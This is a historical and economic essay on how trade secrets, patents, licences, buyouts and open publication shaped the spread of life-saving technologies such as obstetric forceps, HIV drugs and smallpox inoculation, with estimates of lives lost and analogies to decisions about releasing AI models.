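# Open release or restricted access for life-saving technologies: what patents, secrecy and free licensing did, and what this implies for AI

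## Ways to share or withhold an invention, and how to measure what follows

The inventor of a life-saving technology, such as a drug, a surgical instrument or a safety device, has to decide who else may make or use it. Some inventors have kept their methods secret for profit, as the family behind the obstetric forceps did. Others have patented their inventions and either sold them exclusively or licensed them to competitors, and some have published everything without claiming any rights. These decisions affect diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to everyone who could benefit, and therefore who lives and who dies. Companies that build powerful AI systems now face a similar decision when they choose whether to publish a model, sell access to it or keep it to themselves.

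### From secrecy to open publication

The main choices, from the most closed to the most open, are these:

| Choice | What outsiders learn | What outsiders may do | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | Only what the product itself gives away | Use whatever they work out for themselves | When the secret leaks or someone rediscovers it |
| Exclusive patent | The method, in writing | Read it, but not make, use or sell the invention | At expiry, usually 20 years after filing |
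| Voluntary licence | The method, plus any skills the owner passes on | Chosen makers may produce on agreed terms | For those makers, on signing; for the rest, at expiry |
| Patent pool | The method | Makers that the pool approves may produce for listed countries | For those makers, on signing; for the rest, at expiry |
| Free licence | The method | Anyone may produce without payment | At once |
| Publication with no patent | Whatever the inventor writes down | Anything | There is none |

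A trade secret is knowledge whose owner profits by keeping it from others, with no legal time limit and no duty to publish. According to *Trade secret policy*, a page from the United States patent office (USPTO), American law protects this knowledge only while it has value because it is not generally known and its owner makes reasonable efforts to hide it. The *Guide to Trade Secrets and Innovation* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, explains that an owner can sue a thief or a disloyal employee, but generally has no claim against a rival who develops the same thing independently or takes the product apart to see how it works. Secrecy therefore suits a process inside a factory better than an object that any buyer can dismantle. An independent inventor may also patent the process that the owner has been hiding, according to WIPO's *Trade Secrets*.

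A patent is a time-limited legal right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, given in return for publishing how it works. The 1994 TRIPS Agreement, which sets minimum intellectual property rules for members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), requires that protection last at least 20 years from filing and that the applicant describe the invention "in a manner sufficiently clear and complete" for a skilled person to carry it out. An inventor who keeps an invention secret publishes no description, and the secrecy has no set end date. During its term, though, a patent restricts others more than secrecy does, because it binds even someone who comes up with the same invention independently.

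The published description also does not always contain everything a competitor needs. The treaty allows but does not oblige countries to require inventors to disclose the best method they know, and WIPO notes that firms can often patent an invention while keeping closely related information secret. Some of what is missing is know-how, the practical skill that is needed to make or use a technology but that its written description does not convey.

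A patent owner can share an invention to different degrees. A voluntary licence lets chosen makers use the patent on agreed terms. A patent pool gathers patents and licenses them together, so makers do not have to negotiate for each one separately. The best-known medical example is the Medicines Patent Pool, which dates from 2010 and covers drugs for HIV, hepatitis C and tuberculosis in poorer countries. *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2020) reports that more than 60 percent of the pool's licences carry no royalty and that most of the others cost 5 percent of sales. A free licence lets anyone use the patented invention without payment. It may be a promise not to enforce the patent, and the usual example is Volvo's seat belt patent. An inventor who publishes without patenting cannot set conditions on use, but publication prevents anyone else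 from later claiming the invention as new.

Governments can also lift restrictions against the owner's wishes. By granting a compulsory licence, a government lets someone use a patent without the owner's consent. Under the WTO treaty, the would-be user must normally first seek a licence from the owner on reasonable commercial terms, though governments may waive this step in an emergency. The owner must receive "adequate remuneration", and production must mainly serve the domestic market, although a later amendment lets countries make medicines under such licences for export to eligible countries. A less coercive option is a buyout, in which a government or other funder pays to make an invention or secret public.

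Developers of AI models have a similar range of options. An unreleased model stays inside the company that trained it. Restricted access limits use to approved people or organisations. With hosted access, customers use a model over the internet while the developer keeps the weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, and can monitor or end the use. With open weights, the developer publishes those parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, warn against treating these options as a single scale, because a developer can open the weights while keeping the training data or the source code closed. They add that once weights are public, the developer cannot patch the copies or enforce safeguards on them. The patent bargain has no close counterpart among these options, since hosted access lets people use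 a model without showing them how it works, and the developer faces no deadline for publishing it.

### From invention to a life saved

An invention has to meet several conditions before it saves lives. Somebody has to know how to make and use it, and the law has to permit them to. Factories have to produce enough of it at a price that patients or their governments can pay. A nurse or midwife needs the skill to use it properly, and the person it could help has to be willing. Secrecy blocks the knowledge, while a patent blocks the legal permission, which also stops rivals from adding to the supply and lowering the price. Neither has much to do with skill or willingness, so lifting a restriction sometimes achieves little.

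In their book *Access* (2008), Laura Frost and Michael Reich studied six health technologies and sorted the obstacles to access into availability, affordability, adoption and architecture, their term for coordination between organisations. Center for Global Development's *Beyond Prices, Patents, and Logistics* (2009), a review of the book, notes that donors delivered rapid malaria tests to health workers, who tended to leave them unused or ignore the results. It also notes that magnesium sulfate, a treatment for dangerous high blood pressure in pregnancy and the seizures it can cause, was so cheap that producers did not bother to register it in developing countries.

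The losses can accumulate from one step to the next, and permission to copy a drug does not help women who cannot get to a clinic. In hard-to-reach parts of Bangladesh, *Bottleneck analysis of maternal and newborn health services in hard-to-reach areas* put the availability of antenatal care at 75 percent. Only half of the women lived within an hour of a clinic, a third used the service, 13.6 percent received adequate care, and none received fully effective care.

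Delays of this kind are normal for new products too. *Implementing new health interventions in developing countries* (Brooks, Smith and colleagues, 2012) followed four vaccines and three malaria products from regulatory approval to first national use. Five years after approval, no low-income country had begun to use any of the vaccines; after ten years, an average of 4 percent of these countries had. For the malaria products, the figures were 7 percent after five years and 37 percent after ten. Of the five milestones tested, only an initial recommendation from the World Health Organization was associated with earlier use in every statistical analysis, with countries starting use at roughly double the rate. A large international funding commitment, which should make price less of an obstacle, was less consistently associated with earlier use.

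Restricting an invention leads to deaths only where the restriction is what keeps people from using it. Where another obstacle stops them first, releasing the invention openly makes no difference until someone removes that obstacle too.

### Counting the lives

A simple sum expresses the cost:

**Lives lost to a restriction = the sum over years of (people in need) × (reduction in risk of death) × (share reached if open − share reached if restricted)**

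People in need are those who have the disease, or face the danger, in a given year. The reduction in risk is how much the technology lowers one person's chance of dying. If 10 in 100 people die without a drug and 4 in 100 die with it, the reduction is 0.06. The share reached is the fraction of people in need who get the technology and use it properly. The calculation uses two values for this share, one with the restriction and one without it.

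In a hypothetical example, a disease strikes 100,000 people a year and a drug lowers the risk of death by the same 0.06, so treating everyone would save 6,000 lives a year. The patent owner sells the drug alone for two years and then licenses other makers, and the treatment gap closes by the fourth year.

| Year | Share reached if open | Share reached if restricted | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|
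| 1 | 20% | 10% | 600 |
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 1,800 |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 600 |
| Total | | | 3,000 |

If factories could have supplied only 20 percent of patients in year 2 whatever the law allowed, that year's loss would have been zero.

Health planners already use the same arithmetic in the Lives Saved Tool, free software that estimates how a programme affects the survival of mothers and children. Walker, Tam and Friberg (2013), in *Overview of the Lives Saved Tool (LiST)*, illustrate it with 10,000 child deaths from diarrhoea and a new vaccine that prevents half of such deaths among the children it reaches. If it reaches half the children, deaths fall to 7,500. This calculation starts from deaths and the one above starts from people in need, but deaths are just people in need multiplied by their risk of dying. A second measure with the same effectiveness and coverage is applied only to the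 remaining 7,500 deaths, reducing them to 5,625, so that no life saved is counted twice. Historical estimates also need to avoid double counting, since new treatments often arrived alongside cleaner water or better nursing.

The raw total needs two corrections. The first is for inventions that would not exist without the restriction. Suppose the firm in the example developed its drug only because it expected a patent, and that without one nobody would have produced the drug for another three years. The share reached "if open" is then zero throughout, and the restriction has saved 4,800 lives, although the raw total showed 3,000 lost. How often exclusive rights lead to new inventions is disputed, but an accurate count has to include this effect.

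The other correction is for harm from misuse that the restriction prevents. This harm is close to zero for a seat belt, but for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, it can outweigh everything else. A one-in-a-thousand chance of three million deaths is an expected loss of 3,000 lives, enough to cancel the whole benefit of openness in the example. Nobody can estimate chances that small with much confidence, so this is the least certain number in the calculation.

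### What would have happened otherwise

The hardest quantity to estimate is the counterfactual share reached, which is the share of people the invention would have reached if the inventor or the government had chosen differently. The result depends heavily on which alternative the researcher picks. *Lives saved by Global Fund-supported HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria programs* credits the same tuberculosis programmes with saving 1.63 million lives compared with no treatment, but 408,000 compared with the ordinary treatment patients might otherwise have had.

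One way to estimate what would have happened without a barrier is to look at neighbouring countries. Around 2000 the South African government, whose president, Thabo Mbeki, questioned whether HIV causes AIDS, restricted the use of a donated HIV drug and obstructed international grants for treatment. The barrier was government policy rather than a patent or secrecy, but the same calculation applies. *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues, 2008) multiplied each year's AIDS deaths by the gap between the share of patients treated and the share that the country could feasibly have treated. In 2005 there were 320,000 deaths, and 23 percent of patients were treated when 50 percent could have been. Multiplying the deaths by that 27-point gap gives an estimated 86,400 lives lost. The estimated total for 2000 to 2005 was 334,300.

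That estimate depends heavily on the assumed 50 percent ceiling on treatment coverage. Chigwedere and colleagues defend the assumption as cautious, because Botswana reached 85 percent and Namibia 71. With a ceiling of 40 percent, the loss falls to 226,800 lives; with 70 percent, it rises to 503,300. They also count every untreated patient as a life lost, although they estimate that treatment would have added an average of 6.7 years, so their figure of 2.2 million lost years of life is more informative. A later modelling study, *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*, found that treatment averted 1.72 million adult deaths from 2000 to 2014, and that a swift rollout would have averted 2.20 million. That shortfall of 480,000 is of the same order as the earlier estimate, though the periods and methods differ.

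Changes in patent law provide another comparison, but countries do not adopt these laws at random. Drug firms lobby hardest for strong patents where they expect good profits, and they would launch early in those countries anyway, which makes patents look more helpful than they are. Governments with weak courts may adopt strict patent laws for show, which makes patents look useless. Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman, in *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs*, studied launches of 642 drugs in up to 76 countries between 1983 and 2002 and tried to correct for these biases in two ways. They compared each country with itself before and after its law changed, and they used features of political systems that shape patent law but should have no direct effect on drug launches.

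The researchers found that long patents on the drug itself sped up launches. In the model that took patent laws as given, these patents cut the time until a quarter of drugs had launched by somewhat more than 25 percent; in the version built on political features, they cut it by 69 percent. The before-and-after comparison gave less clear results, and some kinds of patent even appeared to slow launches, but the researchers distrust this comparison because it assumes that nothing else relevant changed within a country. The main result matters for the sum above because, if no firm will pay to register and distribute a drug without exclusive rights, the share reached can be smaller under open release than under restricted access. Still, a launch is only a drug's first appearance in a country, and the policies that speed it up also raise the price.

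Researchers can also compare the same product before and after a licence. Galasso and Schankerman did this for 173 products in 129 countries, using records that began five years before the Medicines Patent Pool existed. Because the pool might have picked the most promising drugs, they compared its drugs with others whose owners had negotiated with the pool but failed to agree. Once a drug entered the pool, the chance that at least one generic maker held a licence for a given country rose more than fivefold. In the countries with sales data, which did not include sub-Saharan Africa, a licence was more than seven times as likely for drugs in the pool, but a launch by a licensee was only 40 percent more likely. Counting only licences would therefore have overstated the pool's effect on patients several times over. The pool's licences cover many countries at once, and makers entered only those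 where they expected to earn a profit.

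## A trade secret in childbirth: the obstetric forceps

Obstetric forceps are a pair of metal blades used to draw a baby out by the head when labour has stalled. The Chamberlens, a family of surgeons and physicians in London, probably invented them around 1600 and kept them as a trade secret for more than a century. Medical writers have usually condemned the family for this. Phillips (1935), in *Men-Midwives of the past*, accused them of withholding, for their own gain, knowledge that suffering women badly needed. Banoub, Hill and Bonello, in *Childbirth's hidden revolution*, write that the Chamberlens protected the invention even when someone died as a result. The number of deaths the secrecy caused depends on what else could have saved those women and babies, and on how widely the forceps would have spread if the family had published the design.

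### Obstructed labour and its remedies

In an obstructed labour, the womb keeps contracting but the baby cannot get through the mother's pelvis. The baby's head may be too large or face the wrong way, or childhood rickets may have deformed the pelvis. Without help, a woman could labour for days and then die of bleeding or infection.

In seventeenth-century England, midwives managed births and sent for a surgeon only when they had lost hope for the baby. *Recovering the clinical history of the vectis* (Jenkins, 2019) explains that the surgeon came to remove a dead child and so save the mother. His usual tool was the crotchet, a large sharp hook that generally pierced the baby's head. Percival Willughby, a surgeon in Derby, recorded a typical case from 1646. He reached Ann Frith after a long labour in which her midwife had pulled at her, found the child dead and drew it out with the hook.

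A surgeon or a skilled midwife could sometimes turn the child instead, by reaching into the womb, bringing the feet down and pulling the child out by them. Turning could deliver a living child, but after days of labour the head was often wedged too tightly for it to work. Willughby considered turning the best answer to almost every difficult birth and wrote a manual about it for midwives. He was not trying to keep the manual from them, but according to Phillips, nobody printed it until 1863, so few midwives can have read it.

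With forceps, a practitioner could deliver a baby alive when it was stuck head first. The two blades are shaped like spoons, and later versions have windows cut in them to spread the pressure. The practitioner slides one blade along each side of the head, locks the two together and pulls while the mother pushes, rotating the head if necessary. The Chamberlens' other invention, the vectis, is a single blade of similar shape, about a foot long. The practitioner fits it over one part of the head and levers, pulls or rotates the head until it can pass.

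Neither instrument could get a baby through a pelvis that was too small. *I have suffered something* recounts an 1822 case in Newcastle in which doctors worked with a vectis for about two hours on a woman with a malformed pelvis who had been in labour for more than four days. They failed, and destroyed the baby to save the mother.

### How the family kept the secret

William Chamberlen, a Protestant surgeon, fled France for England with his family in 1569. One of his sons, either Pierre or the younger Peter, probably invented the forceps. Both brothers delivered babies in London, and Pierre attended the wife of James I. Peter's son, known as Dr Peter, attended the birth of the future Charles II. Reid's *Call the midwife! Birth attendance and birth outcomes across history* describes keeping the forceps secret as a way to corner the market in problem births and attract wealthy families. For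 most of the century, the forceps could therefore help only the women whom a few relatives could reach and chose to serve.

Any buyer could have copied the forceps, so the Chamberlens kept the tool to themselves and sold only their services at births, much as an AI developer sells hosted access to a model without releasing it. Popular histories describe elaborate precautions to protect the secret. Banoub and colleagues write that the family arrived in a decorated carriage with a large carved box, blindfolded the patient, and had assistants sing and ring bells to confuse the relatives outside the door. Banoub and colleagues cite no witness from the period, and the details may have been invented later.

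Better evidence comes from a dispute in 1634. Dr Peter asked the king to let him incorporate the midwives of London, which would have required them to attend his lectures and call him to difficult births. The midwives accused him of seeking money and complained to the College of Physicians. The College answered that he had nothing special to teach them except "the use of iron instruments", which other physicians and surgeons handled just as well. His rivals knew that he used iron instruments but were not curious about them. As Jenkins reads it, they assumed that he used the same tools as everyone else.

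In 1670 Dr Peter's son Hugh went to Paris to sell the secret to the French crown for a single large payment. François Mauriceau, the city's leading man-midwife, tested him on a very short woman whose pelvis was so deformed by rickets that Mauriceau had judged delivery impossible. Hugh failed and the woman died, of a ruptured womb according to Phillips. The test was unfair, since no forceps could have succeeded, but the failure ended the negotiation.

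Chamberlen took a copy of Mauriceau's textbook home and published an English translation within about three years. In the preface he announced that he, his father and his two brothers could deliver babies in obstructed labours without hooks. He apologised for not explaining how, writing that the others also lived by this skill and that he could not "publish it without injury to them". The translation sold well, teaching English readers French midwifery and advertising the family's private service.

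In the 1680s the family tried and failed to obtain a patent relating to midwifery. At some point one of them also drafted a petition to the House of Commons, and it came to light in the nineteenth century. According to a description relayed in the physician Gooch's *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery*, the writer lamented the deaths that ignorant midwives caused and hinted that he would reveal a safer method if Parliament granted him a sum of money.

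### From private sale to publication

Around the turn of the eighteenth century the family began to sell the secret itself. Jenkins lists buyers of the forceps in Oxford, Middlesex and the Essex towns of Brentwood and Halstead, and infers that Hugh kept them out of one another's districts. His son, also called Hugh, sold the vectis to John Bamber in the City of London. These sales worked like voluntary licences without a patent, and the buyers had their own reasons to stay silent. Nearly all the practitioners who owned such instruments by the early 1730s hid how they had acquired them, so any list of sales is partly guesswork.

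Historians disagree about whether there was also a sale in the Netherlands, where Hugh the elder spent his later years. Adrian Wilson, a historian of man-midwifery, accepts that there was. In his account, Rogier van Roonhuysen and several fellow surgeons bought the forceps and the vectis from Hugh in about 1694. They then traded in the secret, as did the surgeons who followed them, until the middle of the eighteenth century. Jenkins calls the story unsubstantiated as two Victorian writers told it. Robert Lee stated in 1861 that Hugh had sold the vectis and kept the forceps, and James Aveling supposed in 1882 that he had sold the forceps. Jenkins also points out that the lever Roonhuysen became known for, a flat strip of curved metal, looked very different from either Chamberlen instrument.

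Other versions disagree on the basic facts. The Science Museum Group dates the sale to 1692 and names the buyer as Hendrik van Roonhuysen. According to *Chamberlen, Hugh*, an entry in an old biographical dictionary, two eminent practitioners paid a considerable reward. Banoub and colleagues write that Chamberlen cheated his customer by handing over only one blade, a story that may have arisen because the Dutch lever was a single piece. None of these versions comes with evidence. Roonhuysen did not make public whatever he bought or invented, and the few students who learned his method paid a high price for it.

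A buyer could own the forceps and still be unable to use them. James Douglas, one of the London buyers, described an attempt in 1702 in which he could not fasten the blades firmly enough to pull. After three tries, or about an hour, one blade bent straight, and he left the woman undelivered. Jenkins attributes this to a lack of skill and supervision, since the man who had probably sold Douglas the instrument was abroad. Douglas complained that the blades "were not made right", so he may have lacked a competent toolmaker as well as a teacher.

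The last member of the family to practise midwifery, Chamberlen Walker, died in 1732. The next year Edmund Chapman, the buyer in Halstead, described the forceps in print and wrote that they were "now well known by all the principal men of the profession". The first edition of his book, *An essay on the improvement of midwifery*, had no picture of them. One appeared in the second edition in 1735 and, at about the same time, in a posthumous collection of cases by William Giffard, another buyer. Private sales had already spread the knowledge among leading practitioners, and the restriction ended without any law or court ruling when the buyers stopped keeping the secret after the family had left the trade.

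The vectis did not appear in English print for another fifty years. Thomas Denman, the leading man-midwife of his day, named it in 1783 and described how to use it in 1790, although Wilson argues that practitioners had used it widely for decades. In 1813, a resident of Woodham Mortimer Hall, the family's former home in Essex, found a box of both instruments hidden beneath a trapdoor in the attic, the first proof that the family had owned them.

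### What publication changed

Once the forceps were public, anyone could copy them, but most women with obstructed labours still did not benefit. The best figures come from *Some Calculations of the Number of Accidents or Deaths*, which the physician Bland published in 1781, nearly half a century after Chapman's book. It covers 1,897 women delivered since 1774 under the care of a London charity. Seventeen of these births were "laborious", Bland's term for difficult head-first births. In eight of the 17, the attendants performed a craniotomy, which reduces the size of the baby's head so that it can pass and kills the child if it is still alive. In four they used only a single blade of a forceps, and in five the baby eventually came out unaided.

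The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry *Chamberlen-type obstetrical forceps* also says the instrument was common knowledge by the 1730s but slow to come into wide use. *Forceps Delivery during the Last Fifty Years* recalls a paper by Tyler Smith from the early days of the Obstetrical Society of London. According to Smith, British practitioners in 1858 were still performing craniotomy twice as often as the French and four times as often as the Germans. He urged his colleagues to use forceps more.

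Some of this reluctance was sensible, because forceps in untrained hands could tear the mother and crush the child. William Hunter, one of London's most prominent men-midwives, said of instruments that "where they may save one, they murder twenty". The midwife Sarah Stone alleged in 1737 that young men fresh from apprenticeships to barber-surgeons killed more mothers and children than the most ignorant midwives did. *A Treatise on the Art of Midwifery* (1760), by another midwife, Nihell, attacked men's growing use of instruments. Stone and Nihell competed with these men for work, which is a reason to discount what they wrote, but Hunter had no such motive. His ratio was still rhetorical, and nobody at the time kept a count.

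Reid explains that forceps could save a child in a difficult birth who would otherwise have been stillborn. In a normal birth they had no medical benefit and risked injury and infection, which could be fatal, but a busy doctor had a reason to use them anyway because they shortened the wait. In early twentieth-century Derbyshire, women delivered by doctors were six to seven times more likely to develop puerperal fever, an infection after childbirth, than women delivered by midwives. Some of that gap arose because doctors saw more of the difficult cases, but Reid also blames unnecessary interference and infections that doctors carried from other patients.

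Teaching strongly influenced which instrument spread. Students had to see and feel deliveries, and William Smellie, the most famous British man-midwife of the eighteenth century, treated poor women for free if they let his pupils watch, according to Historic UK's *The Curious History of Obstetric Forceps*. Jenkins argues that the vectis was harder to teach than the forceps because it demanded a subtle touch best learned through apprenticeship, whereas a lecturer could reduce the forceps to rules and explain them to a large class. When medical schools moved to large classes in the nineteenth century, the forceps took over, and by the early twentieth century the vectis had gone out of use. Both tools were free to copy throughout, and Denman had thought the vectis at least as good.

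### The midwife's hands and the doctor's forceps

If the forceps were essential to saving women, practitioners who had them should have lost fewer mothers than equally skilled practitioners who did not. Løkke (2018) made nearly this comparison in *Mrs Stone and Dr Smellie*, where she set out to estimate how maternal mortality (the proportion of births in which the mother dies) differed in eighteenth-century Britain between untrained midwives, expert midwives and Smellie. Stone, who represents the expert midwives, had served six years under her mother, studied anatomy and attended autopsies. At her busiest, she delivered more than 300 women a year in Somerset. She reported using instruments only four times in her career and believed that at least nineteen in twenty instrumental deliveries were unnecessary.

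Løkke finds that Stone and Smellie worked in very similar ways, except that she used her hands where he used forceps. Both could perform the same invasive procedures for the same deadly complications, which untrained midwives and most surgeons could not. Both also left normal births alone, and Løkke considers this the key to their low maternal mortality, because the procedures would have killed women who did not need them. She calculates the death rate expected when births were attended in their style, and concludes that the spread of their techniques can explain why maternal mortality fell in Britain.

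That conclusion suggests that the forceps were replaceable, at least for mothers. Women lacked attendants who knew how to intervene and when not to, and the Chamberlens' secrecy was only one reason for the shortage. Stone's book shows how hard such skill was to pass on. She wrote that she could stop violent bleeding within ten minutes by touch, and that she would gladly share the method with other midwives. Modern readers cannot tell from her account what she did, though she may have squeezed the womb between her hands.

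Reid disputes that better midwifery drove the national decline in maternal mortality. If midwifery had been the cause, mothers' deaths in childbirth should have fallen faster than deaths from other causes. But fathers' mortality, which midwifery could not have reduced, fell at the same rate. This suggests a cause that affected both sexes, such as a lighter burden of infectious disease. The objection seems strong against Løkke's account of the trend, but it does not undermine her comparison of the two practitioners. The timing is also evidence against the forceps as the cause. On Reid's figures, maternal mortality fell from about 1650 to 1800, so the decline began some eighty years before the design was published and stopped in the century when forceps became common.

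Trained attendants could still prevent many deaths where a government supplied enough of them. *Midwives and Maternal Mortality* (Pettersson-Lidbom, 2015) used abrupt changes in the number of licensed midwives in different parts of Sweden between 1830 and 1894 to isolate their effect, and found that doubling the number cut maternal mortality by 20 to 40 percent. Swedish midwives learned to use instruments and could take charge of complicated births, which English law later forbade English midwives to do.

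Forceps had more potential to save babies than mothers, because delivery with hands and hooks often saved the mother at the child's expense. In the difficult labours that Stone chose for her book, 3 of 47 mothers and 25 babies died. Many of those women had been in labour for about 60 hours before anyone sent for her. Seven of the 1,897 women in Bland's register died, three after haemorrhage and four of puerperal fever, and he lists none of these deaths among the 17 laborious labours. If forceps had replaced craniotomy in every one of those labours, they would have saved up to eight children and perhaps no mothers. Long-run statistics cannot settle how many babies the forceps saved, because parish registers did not record stillbirths and historians have to estimate them from other deaths.

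### How many babies the secret cost

The illustrative calculation below applies the lives-lost formula to babies, per 100,000 births. Here, the people in need are babies stuck head first, since forceps did little for other babies.

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Babies in need, per 100,000 births | 422 | 1,470 |
| Reduction in the baby's risk of death | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Share reached if the forceps were public | 3% | 33% |
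| Share reached under secrecy | about 0% | about 0% |
| **Babies lost per 100,000 births** | **3** | **257** |

The low figure for need is Bland's rate of craniotomy, 8 in 1,897. The high figure is based on Danish records in *Fødselshjælp i 1700- og 1800-tallet* (Løkke, 2020), a set of lecture slides on the history of childbirth, which show that 6.9 percent of births in East Jutland between 1862 and 1876 involved an invasive procedure. Many of these procedures would have been for babies lying in the wrong position, so the high figure includes only 17 in 80 of them. That is the share of laborious labours among Bland's births that were either laborious or abnormally presented.

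The low estimate of the reduction in risk is based on Bland's notes on his eight craniotomy patients. Two of them later gave birth to full-sized, healthy children, so their pelvises were evidently wide enough and forceps might have saved the earlier babies. The estimate assumes that forceps could not have saved the other six babies. The high estimate assumes that forceps would have saved all 25 babies who died in Stone's 47 difficult labours.

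The share reached is the weakest input. In Bland's register, attendants used a forceps blade in 4 of the 12 births they ended with instruments, or 33 percent. The high estimate assumes that every woman in England could have had care as good as this London charity's from 1600 onwards. *Deaths in childbed from the eighteenth century to 1935* (1986) reports that medical men did not commonly attend normal births until about 1730, and then only in towns, so the low estimate uses roughly a tenth of the London share. That tenth is an assumption, because nobody counted how many women lived within reach of a practitioner who could have used the forceps.

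This input also affects the result most. Starting from the low estimate of 3 babies, using the high figure for risk alone raises the result to 7, for need alone to 11, and for reach alone to 35. In a country with 100,000 births a year, secrecy over the 133 years from 1600 to 1732 would have led to about 420 deaths on the low estimate and 34,000 on the high one. The high rate is still only about 6 percent of the stillbirths that Bland recorded, so most babies who died at birth would have died even if the forceps had been in the public domain.

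For mothers the loss was probably smaller, since a practitioner without forceps could still have used hooks or delivered by hand as skillfully as Stone. But Wilson found that women feared the surgeon's arrival more than childbirth itself, because it generally meant that the baby was lost. If families had known that a surgeon might deliver a living child, they might have sent for him a day or two sooner, which would have saved some mothers. No figures exist for that effect.

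Needless use of forceps also did harm, which counts against these gains. In the East Jutland records, 3.2 percent of mothers died after births with an invasive procedure and 0.5 percent after normal ones. Most of that gap must reflect the danger these women were already in. If a tenth of it came from the procedure itself, about 1,200 needless forceps deliveries per 100,000 births would have killed three mothers, enough to offset the babies saved in the low estimate. Offsetting the high estimate would take a needless forceps delivery at nearly every birth.

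Both estimates also assume that the forceps would have been invented without the monopoly. The brothers did have another reason to look for a better instrument, since a surgeon who delivered living babies would attract patients. But if they persisted only because they expected to keep the method in the family, then without secrecy there would have been no forceps to publish, and secrecy caused fewer deaths than either estimate implies.

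## Paying for disclosure, and restrictions that failed: vaccination and ether

In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen offered the secret of the forceps to the French crown. His proposal was close to a buyout, in which the public pays once and everyone may then use the invention. A buyout rewards the inventor, and patients do not have to wait for a secret to leak or a patent to expire, but it is difficult to agree on a price.

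The economist Kenneth Arrow explained why in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". A careful seller therefore reveals nothing before the sale, and the buyer has to pay for something he has not seen. Arrow noted that this problem, known as Arrow's information paradox, disappears if the seller has a legal right over the use of the information, such as a patent, because a buyer can then read the description and still has to pay. Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, objects that buyers often know in advance whether a secret would be relevant to them, and instead doubt whether the seller really has the knowledge or will disclose it honestly.

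A seller can get around the paradox by demonstrating the result and hiding the method. Chamberlen tried this in Paris, but the test case was impossible, so the crown learned nothing about what he was offering.

### Parliament buys a cure for bladder stones

The British Parliament completed such a purchase in 1739. Joanna Stephens had offered to sell the country her secret remedy for bladder stones for £5,000. According to the British Association of Urological Surgeons' page *18th Century quack or medical pioneer?*, a public subscription raised only £1,356, and her supporters turned to Parliament. A committee of 22 doctors, politicians and scientists examined four patients before and after they took the remedy, and declared them cured.

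The terms dealt with both halves of Arrow's problem. The trial let Parliament judge the remedy by its effects, and the Act promised the reward only "upon a proper discovery to be made by her", according to the heading of Stephens's *Whitehall, June 19* (1739). "Discovery" here meant disclosure, and trustees named in the Act ordered her disclosure to be published.

The recipe consisted of a powder of eggshells and snails, a drink of boiled herbs, soap and honey, and pills containing more snails, soap and seeds. Most of this was probably useless. BAUS notes that the alkaline soap can dissolve stones made of urate, so some patients may have benefited. But a trial of four people, with no untreated patients for comparison, could not show which ingredient worked, or how often. Parliament had avoided paying for a secret it had not seen, but it had paid a very large sum based on this trial.

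The Chamberlens reportedly petitioned the Commons for a similar bargain over the forceps, but the evidence is second-hand, and nothing suggests that Parliament ever considered the petition.

### The Suttons' secret and how rivals copied it

Before vaccination, the main protection against smallpox was inoculation, which meant deliberately infecting a healthy person with matter from a smallpox patient. The resulting illness was usually mild and left the person immune. English doctors had made the procedure slow and unpleasant by requiring weeks of purging and bleeding beforehand and a deep cut in the arm.

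Robert Sutton, a Suffolk surgeon, began advertising a gentler form of inoculation in 1757, and his son Daniel opened his own inoculation house in Essex in 1763. Their patients paid up to seven guineas a week for board and treatment, according to Valentine's *Suttonian Inoculation in Eighteenth-Century Scotland*. The family also trained partners, gave them rights to particular districts and took a share of their fees. The James Lind Library's *Observation and experimentation in developing the Suttonian method of inoculation* reports that Daniel inoculated 22,000 people between 1763 and 1766, of whom only three died. The Suttons advertised their successes, so these figures may be too favourable, but even a death rate several times higher would have been far below the one in 300 that medical witnesses later gave for inoculation in England generally.

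The family kept secret what was in the pills and powders patients took before and after the procedure. Rival physicians soon recognised the symptoms of mercury poisoning in Sutton's patients. One of them, Thomas Ruston, concluded that the chief ingredient was calomel, a mercury compound, according to *Sutton's Thunder Stolen*, a chapter in Gavin Weightman's biography of Daniel. William Watson, another contemporary, tested whether mercury made inoculated smallpox milder and found that it did not.

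The secret medicine was therefore the least valuable part of the method. Bennett (2021), in a review of Gavin Weightman's *The Great Inoculator*, lists the obvious improvements as a shorter preparation, fresh smallpox matter and a cool recovery. The James Lind Library adds a tiny, shallow puncture. Patients and their attendants could observe nearly all of this. The physician Thomas Dimsdale described the new method in *The present method of inoculating for the small-pox* (1767), which reached a third edition within the year. A translation helped spread the method to the rest of Europe.

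Daniel Sutton had been in business on his own for about four years when Dimsdale's book appeared. Imitators multiplied, many of them without medical training, and most got results as good as the Suttons'. Prices fell, and from the 1770s the family struggled to keep its dominance. Daniel did not publish his own account until 1796, when few people still needed it.

Faster copying saved lives but also endangered people who had not been inoculated, because they could catch smallpox from inoculated patients. A *Report from the Committee of the House of Commons* (1802) compared London burials in the 42 years before inoculation with those from 1731 to 1772. Smallpox's share had risen from 72 to 89 in every 1,000, and the committee blamed inoculation for spreading the disease. Other changes in a growing city may also explain the rise, and the comparison ends just as the Suttons' imitators were becoming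 numerous. Still, inoculated patients did infect people who had never agreed to take the risk.

### Jenner publishes first and is paid later

Edward Jenner's alternative was to inoculate people with cowpox, a mild disease that protected against smallpox and did not spread through the air. Dairy workers in Gloucestershire already believed that catching cowpox protected them. Jenner showed that it could be passed from one person's arm to another's, and in 1798 he published the method without restriction.

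Four years later Jenner asked Parliament for a reward, and the Commons committee asked medical witnesses how much he would have earned by keeping his method secret. Several said £10,000 a year. One of them, Bradley, thought it would have doubled after five years, and the president of the Medical Society of London said Jenner might have become the richest man in the kingdom. Another witness, the physician Lettsom, cited the Suttons as evidence that Jenner could have kept the secret for a long time.

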